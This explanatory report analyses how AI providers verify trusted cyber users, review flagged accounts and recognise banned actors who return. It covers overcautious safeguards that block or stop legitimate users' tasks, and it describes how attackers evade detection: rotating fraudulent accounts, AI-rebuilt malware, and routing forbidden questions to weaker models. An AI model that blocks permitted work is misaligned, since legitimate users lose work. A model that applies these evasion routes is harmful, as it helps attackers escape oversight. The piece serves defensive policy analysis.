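When a provider can't tell from a request whether someone is an attacker, it can check who the person is. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in 2026 for this purpose, acknowledging that its monitors might affect security professionals while it adjusted the monitors. OpenAI allowed approved defenders to do more work, such as analysing malware and testing whether a software fix works, but continued to block activities such as stealing passwords and breaking into other people's systems.

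The programme now has different levels. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests, while Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. The Next Web reports how often GPT-5.6 models completed requests for advanced work, such as combining exploits or getting past a login:

| Access | Completed requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
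| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to the results for these requests because Sol itself still refused them. The results changed much more with a different model, which OpenAI gives only to customers it trusts. For the most advanced work, OpenAI therefore relies much more on the customer's identity than on the content of the request.

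Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works on the same principle. It originally had one level of access, but Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had three. Approved users can still be blocked by mistake. Fintable (2026) reproduces an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team offers approved users a form for reporting wrongful blocks and explains that ransomware development remains prohibited for everyone.

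Verification would improve precision in the million-account example. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,990 wrongly flagged customers are security professionals and 5,000 of them get verified. If the detector then excludes their authorised work, it flags 950 malicious accounts and 4,990 legitimate ones. Precision nearly doubles to 16%, but most of the flagged customers are still legitimate.

The programmes also exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic doesn't offer its programme on its free plan, and OpenAI is restricting access in countries it considers high-risk. A student or an independent researcher may have more trouble proving a legitimate purpose than an employee of a large security company, even if both do equally harmless work.

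A verified account is also more valuable to a thief. OpenAI requires individual members who use its most capable cyber models to turn on stronger account security. Approval alone doesn't reduce refusals. Customers must also switch on Daybreak for the requests that need it, so a company can keep the standard safeguards on projects unrelated to security testing.

### Reviewing accounts

Verification doesn't stop fake IT workers, because they don't need special access to answer email. In such cases, a provider has to review the whole account, and its response should depend on how confident it is that the user is an attacker. A precision of 8.7% might justify an extra automated check, but it is far too low to justify bans, because more than 90% of flags would be false.

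OpenAI calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool". Instead of banning a user, it can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict some abilities or ask the user to apply for verified access. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an earlier system in which OpenAI sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and told the user. Repeated flags could lead to measures against the account. A weaker answer annoys an innocent programmer but does much less damage than losing the account.

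OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This is a sensible way to act on uncertain evidence, but if OpenAI counted the extra refusals as new evidence of risk, a wrongly flagged user could look more suspicious simply because the model had become stricter.

#### Wrongful bans

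Human review can correct many errors, but it takes a lot of time. At 15 minutes each, the 10,940 flagged accounts in the example would take 2,735 hours, or about 68 working weeks for one person. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they correctly clear 98% of the legitimate accounts and confirm 95% of the malicious ones, the provider will ban about 903 attackers and 200 innocent customers, so roughly one ban in five or six would be wrongful.

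Sometimes the activity is malicious but the account holder is innocent. A ShinyHunters affiliate stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Banning the account would stop the attacker but also punish the victim of the theft. Cancelling the stolen key and warning the company would be fairer.

A similar problem arises when thousands of people use an app that a business has built on a provider's model. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off everyone else. This works only if the business uses the identifiers, and a dishonest business could assign misleading ones.

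When an agent is doing the work, even a temporary mistake by a safeguard can disrupt a legitimate user's task. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

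#### Privacy

Judging intent from context requires a provider to look at more of what its customers write. OpenAI scans all conversations with GPT-5.6 for the sensitive subjects, but when it used past conversations to predict the model's behaviour, it included only those of users who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Recognising a fake IT worker might require a person to read months of someone's conversations, which is much more intrusive than an automated scan of a single message.

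In the million-account example, sending every flagged account to human review would expose the conversations of 9,990 legitimate customers. Many would probably be security professionals, whose chats may describe unfixed weaknesses in their clients' systems. A second, independent signal would reduce the number of legitimate customers exposed to about 100. But if that signal required identity documents or longer records from every customer, the provider would be collecting more information about a million people to protect the privacy of fewer than 10,000.

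## Whether behaviour identifies the same actor again

A provider detects misuse by looking for conduct that attackers have in common, but to recognise someone it has already banned, it also needs conduct that sets that person apart from other attackers. Some of this distinguishing conduct may be harmless on its own.

Anthropic banned a user in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. The user also used this routine to advertise retail brands. Plenty of marketers ask for batches of posts, so the routine is poor evidence of political manipulation. But if a new account used the same template to praise the same Kenyan minister as the banned user, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect that the user was back.

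### How rare a match has to be

Suppose a provider keeps behavioural profiles of 1,000 banned actors and compares each with 100,000 new accounts a month, which makes 100 million comparisons. Suppose also that 200 of the actors return with one account each, and the profiles correctly match 160 of them.

| Chance that a profile matches an unrelated account | False matches a month | Share of matches that are correct |
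|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 62% |

Every new customer is compared with 1,000 profiles, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison gives each one about a 9.5% chance of falsely matching at least one profile. That makes the rate almost useless here, although it would be excellent for a detector that checks each account once. A profile therefore has to describe very unusual behaviour.

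### Why technique labels identify almost nobody

Broad labels apply to far too many actors to identify the same one again. Microsoft gave "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques" to all five groups in its 2024 post, so the label can't distinguish between them.

Several labels together identify an actor better than one label does, but still not well enough. Of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic mapped to ATT&CK, 560 involved malware development. If techniques were independent, about 362 of those accounts would also have disguised code or data, and about 203 of those would also have collected files from a computer. Adding attempts to disable security tools would leave about 111, and adding process injection would leave about 34. The real number is probably higher, because people who write malware often want to disguise it too. Adding lateral movement would narrow the 34 to about two, but only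 54 of the 832 accounts involved it, so it can't help with most actors.

The techniques recorded for an actor also change with the task. Someone who writes malware in March and sorts stolen emails in May could produce two lists of techniques with nothing in common, even from the same account. Labelling errors would add more mismatches. Both problems support Strom and colleagues' warning to analysts against identifying attackers from techniques alone.

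AI may be making it harder to recognise an actor by its behaviour. Anthropic's investigators no longer consider sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since a lone criminal can now do work that once required a state's resources. Different attackers also download the same software. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking actor that attacked AI companies, and GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, both used public frameworks for running attacks with AI agents, and these frameworks are similar enough that the two actors' techniques could easily look alike.

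Procedures are much more distinctive than techniques. One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League party. Their program, "fake_news_3.py", always requested 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for making images. In ATT&CK, this falls under the technique Written Content (T1683.001), which would cover almost any propagandist who uses a chatbot. Very few other customers are likely to request the same items in the same numbers.

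But the operator could change those numbers in under a minute. So a trace can be both distinctive and easy to change, which is a problem for anyone applying the Pyramid of Pain to AI platforms.

### What each trace costs to change

For a banned user of an AI model, Bianco's ranking might look like this, from the cheapest trace to change to the most expensive:

| Trace | What changing it takes | How well it identifies one actor |
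|---|---|---|
| Account, payment method and address | Registering, buying or stealing new ones | Very well, unless a reseller's customers share them |
| Wording of prompts | Rewriting them, or having another model do it | Poorly for the language used, well for long standing instructions |
| Code, templates and instruction files | Editing or rebuilding them, increasingly with AI | Well for private files, poorly for public tools |
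| Websites, personas and channels | Giving up a brand and starting again | Well |
| Targets, working routine and internal reports | Changing what an employer or client wants | Often poorly, because related organisations want similar things |

#### Accounts and addresses

Just Security, a publication on law and national security, reports that when Anthropic banned accounts used to copy Claude's abilities, others replaced them within hours. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to make patterns harder to find.

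Smaller operators also return after being banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic recognised the operator again but hasn't explained how.

Traces that are easy to change are still useful against someone who needs many accounts. Getting a new payment card for one account is a minor inconvenience, but finding a separate card and address for each of several thousand is a lot of work, so large operations tend to reuse them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes accounts linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic attributed three copying campaigns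 to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata and other infrastructure evidence, and in some cases industry partners confirmed the attribution.

Shared infrastructure can also link unrelated people. Anthropic traced one account to proxies that a banned group of accounts had used, but the account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A behavioural profile of that account would have combined all of them. After Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to a second pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Addresses could identify the reseller, but to tell its customers apart Anthropic would need something in the requests, such as the fixed prompt that Alibaba's software inserted into each one.

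#### Wording

The language of a prompt can reveal where its writer comes from, even when the published text does not. In August 2026 OpenAI described a group of users who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told the model to remove any sign that they were Russian. Readers on Substack or LinkedIn saw only the English. But millions of people write to chatbots in Russian, so the language narrows the search without identifying anyone.

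Specialised vocabulary further narrows down who the actor might be. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that used terms associated with China's police and public security system, and one user called their own fake accounts a "water army". These terms helped OpenAI judge whose interests the accounts served, but could not establish which institution the users worked for.

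Standing instructions can be far more distinctive. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates used an AI persona called "Deadshot" and gave it the same mission in hundreds of sessions. Anthropic reports that influence operations increasingly keep such instructions in files, along with lists of banned words and approved sources. These files save operators work, but an operator who reuses one on a new account gives the provider a good way to recognise them. The operator could have another model paraphrase the file to avoid this, although the new version would still have to describe the same mission.

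#### Code and tools

AI can now do much of the work of replacing a lost tool, so tools may be easier for attackers to change than Bianco's ranking suggests. Anthropic argues that attackers such as the Russian group GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after each detection, have shifted the burden back to defenders.

A victim sees a new file each time, while the provider can see the whole cycle of testing, rewriting and retesting. That cycle could help the provider detect misuse, but other groups may copy it. To recognise GTG-20006 in particular, the provider would need details such as the names of the group's private tools.

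#### Brands

The best example of a returning actor does not fit the Pyramid's order. In October 2024 OpenAI reported on Stop News, a Russian operation that posted propaganda on websites posing as African and British news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes its return a year later.

The operators had been unusually heavy users of AI-generated images, but now they rarely asked for any. Instead they had ChatGPT write scripts for short news videos, which they apparently made with other companies' AI tools. They changed these habits but kept their old news outlets, even though Bianco ranked a domain name as much easier to replace than behaviour.

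The operators may have kept the brand because a client was paying for it. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a marketing company that runs influence operations for hire. The operators may also not have bothered to change the brand. The size of the audience doesn't explain why they kept it, since the main Africa-focused account on X had only 172 followers in August 2025.

The French agency VIGINUM noticed that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. If the reports caused the drop, describing the habit publicly made it less useful for recognising the same actor again.

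#### Targets and routines

Targets are hard to change, since an employee of a police bureau can't decide to monitor farmers instead of dissidents. But different actors can easily have the same targets. Anthropic describes one set of accounts linked to Chinese municipal police and state security, and another that it thinks belonged to a contractor working for government clients. Users in both sets told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese state and used templates to produce regular briefings on dissidents. A provider that matched accounts only by targets and routine could easily have mistaken the two sets for the work of one actor.

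Internal reports are more useful because they contain names. According to Bot Mutiny, Dark Clark's operators described the fake research centre in reports for their superior, and appeared to control it through an invented person called Mia Clark.

A superior may keep demanding reports whatever happens to an account. But an operator who learns that the reports help the provider identify the group can write them by hand or with a local model, and the provider would then no longer see the routine.

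### What linked the accounts in 2026

Investigators usually combined several kinds of evidence. In the August case, OpenAI started with AI-generated social media posts and found a campaign to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. One operator wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. The shared channel strongly links the two operators, and OpenAI could see this link only by comparing their requests with what appeared on Telegram.

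| Case | Behaviour | Indicators and outside evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (OpenAI, August) | Prompts in Russian; instructions to hide Russian origins; work for the same channel | VPNs; posts matched to outside accounts | How OpenAI first grouped the ChatGPT accounts |
| Dark Clark (OpenAI, October) | Prompts mainly in Russian; reports to a superior | VPNs; a fake persona and research centre | Which organisation was responsible |
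| Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation (OpenAI, October) | Prompts mainly in Persian; articles pitched to editors | VPNs; nearly 100 articles under seven false names | Who the operators were |
| Bangladeshi fake news (Anthropic, September) | Fixed batches of text from one program | The program's name; storage folders; videos on social media | What first drew Anthropic's attention |
| Chinese municipal surveillance (Anthropic, September) | Similar work for local security bodies | One VPN exit address in two of three cases | How many unrelated people used that address |
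| Iranian opposition network (Anthropic, September) | The same working instructions in every workspace | A shared AI agent platform; the operators' jobs at opposition media | How centrally the leadership controlled it |

VPNs appear repeatedly in these cases, but using one is weak evidence of anything. Millions of people use VPNs, and someone in Russia or Iran needs one to reach these services. A shared exit address is better evidence, though a commercial VPN may send thousands of customers through the same address.

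The Iranian opposition case comes closest to identification by behaviour. Anthropic found no shared account infrastructure and no visible signs of coordination between the users, but they used the same platform and instructions and repeatedly referred to the same leadership. These similarities linked them to an organisation, the People's Mojahedin, but might not be enough to distinguish one of its employees from another.

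"The same actor" can mean the same person, the same team or the same client. Anthropic linked two Iranian surveillance units because both were building software for one central database, although they shared neither code nor staff and used Claude in different ways. It grouped suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters by their approach and aims, although they seemed to have their own tools and routines. A profile of how one unit or affiliate behaves would probably not identify the others.

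Two companies can also trace separate activity to the same organisation. Anthropic linked a propagandist in the Central African Republic to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found signs of a connection between Dark Clark and Politology but did not firmly attribute the campaign to it. If both companies are right, they may have banned different people working for the same organisation.

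Two operations that post similar content may not be run by the same actor. An X account in the tech and tariffs campaign posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, Nine-emdash Line, had also shared. OpenAI decided that this was not enough to prove a connection. Its caution was probably right, since it had already reported that several Chinese campaigns reused images, videos and hashtags from older operations.

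Linking accounts can also reveal ones that no misuse detector would find. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team developing software for attack drones. Eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If Anthropic had banned just the ninth, the team could have continued on one of the other eight.

#### How well recognition works

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, partners and public sources. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the September report through its own detections and investigations, and the other two cases began with outside tips. This suggests that Anthropic relies less on tips than OpenAI did in 2024, although companies choose which cases to publish.

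In five of the nine cases, Anthropic built detectors for the operation's "behavioral signatures" in case similar activity appeared again. It doesn't describe the signatures or report how many returning actors the detectors have caught and how many innocent users they have flagged. Unlike a description of the signatures, those numbers probably wouldn't help actors evade the detectors.

### Moving to a model nobody watches

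Even a provider that could recognise every returning actor could do so only on its own platform. A banned actor can switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on a private computer. The operation may then continue where the provider can't see it.

Anthropic's own cases show that this happens:

- Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and eventually gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker.
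- The virology platform automatically sent biology questions to more permissive models. Its developer even wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude.
- A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the engineering work but not the surveillance.

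Other attackers use several models from the start, as the attacker in the Mexican government breach did. OpenAI found Chinese-speaking users asking ChatGPT how to use DeepSeek to automate more of their phishing and malware work.

Even after an account is gone, an operation leaves traces with its victims and the public. Philstar, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the Nine-emdash Line network on X, where it had kept running after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, a check anyone with a search engine could have done. But these discoveries come after publication or a break-in, so losing the account still means losing the chance to stop an attack while the attacker is preparing it.

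Another reply is that the actor may lose access to a more capable model, which is plausible for difficult work. Alibaba ran thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, which it is unlikely to have done if its own models were as good. A Chinese military researcher kept using Claude while also running a model on an internal network. Anthropic also points out that a ban can interrupt a project before the actor finishes building it, though a weapons team in Yemen already had simulation software that did not depend on Claude.

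All this evidence comes from people who stayed or came back. An actor who switched to an open-weight model and was satisfied with it wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records. What an actor loses by switching also depends on the task. Someone who needs help finding unknown flaws in security software may lose a lot, while someone who wants 50 social media posts loses almost nothing.

### Sharing between providers

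If an actor moves to another company that can read the actor's prompts, the first provider can warn the second. In February 2024, Microsoft committed to promptly notifying another company when it detects a known threat actor using that company's AI, and to sharing relevant data so that the company can check the findings and act under its own policies. The commitment applies only to Microsoft, and it doesn't specify what data is relevant or how to describe behaviour.

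Competing AI companies do warn each other about misuse. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic found related activity on Claude, banned the account and built a detector for the account's routine. It also told other AI companies which of their models the fraudulent dating apps had used.

Public reports can serve the same purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI said that a report by Anthropic had allowed it to link an influence operation on Claude to A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have made this link from its own records alone.

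AI companies also do some organised sharing, particularly on distillation. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* reports that OpenAI confirmed taking part in this sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Citing unnamed people, the news site adds that companies are unsure what they may share under antitrust guidance. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that US agencies have recommended sharing intelligence across providers to stop such copying. Companies have a commercial reason to cooperate against people who copy their models but less to gain from warning each other about a romance scammer, so cooperation on distillation is limited evidence that they cooperate on other misuse.

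#### What providers send each other

Most of what Anthropic published for other defenders in September consists of indicators. For the dating apps, it listed domains, an IP address and the names of app packages. For the French advertising agency, it gave a sample of the fake news sites and an identifier from their shared hosting that tied the whole network to one account. For some of the surveillance cases, it also gave "operational signatures" (output formats and typical vocabulary). These describe behaviour, but Anthropic listed them under indicators and in no format that another company could load into a detector.

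Providers could use ATT&CK as a common format for describing hacking techniques, but the recipient could not tell from a technique number which actor to look for. The Kenyan case shows that the level of detail matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published what the tip in that case contained, so the entries below are only examples of what one provider could send another.

| Information shared | What the recipient could do |
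|---|---|
| An email address | Find the actor at once, if the actor reused it |
| "LLM-supported social engineering" | Almost nothing |
| "Asks for exactly 50 posts at a time, with the hashtag #PowerReliefKE" | Search recent conversations, until the campaign changes its hashtag |
| "Uses the same template to advertise Kenyan shops" | Recognise the actor between political campaigns, with some risk of flagging other marketers |

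When one provider shares a pattern with another, the sender's false-positive rate might not apply to the recipient's customers. A pattern that matches one account in a million at a company used mostly by programmers might match hundreds in a million at a company popular with advertising agencies. Each provider would have to test the pattern on its own traffic before acting on it.

If providers share descriptions of an actor's behaviour privately instead of publishing them, the actor doesn't learn which habits to drop. But private sharing also makes mistakes harder to notice. If one provider wrongly decides that a Nairobi marketing agency is the banned propagandist and passes on a description of its routine, three other companies could find the same routine and ban the agency too. Their findings would look like independent confirmation, but would show only that the agency writes its advertisements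 the same way everywhere.
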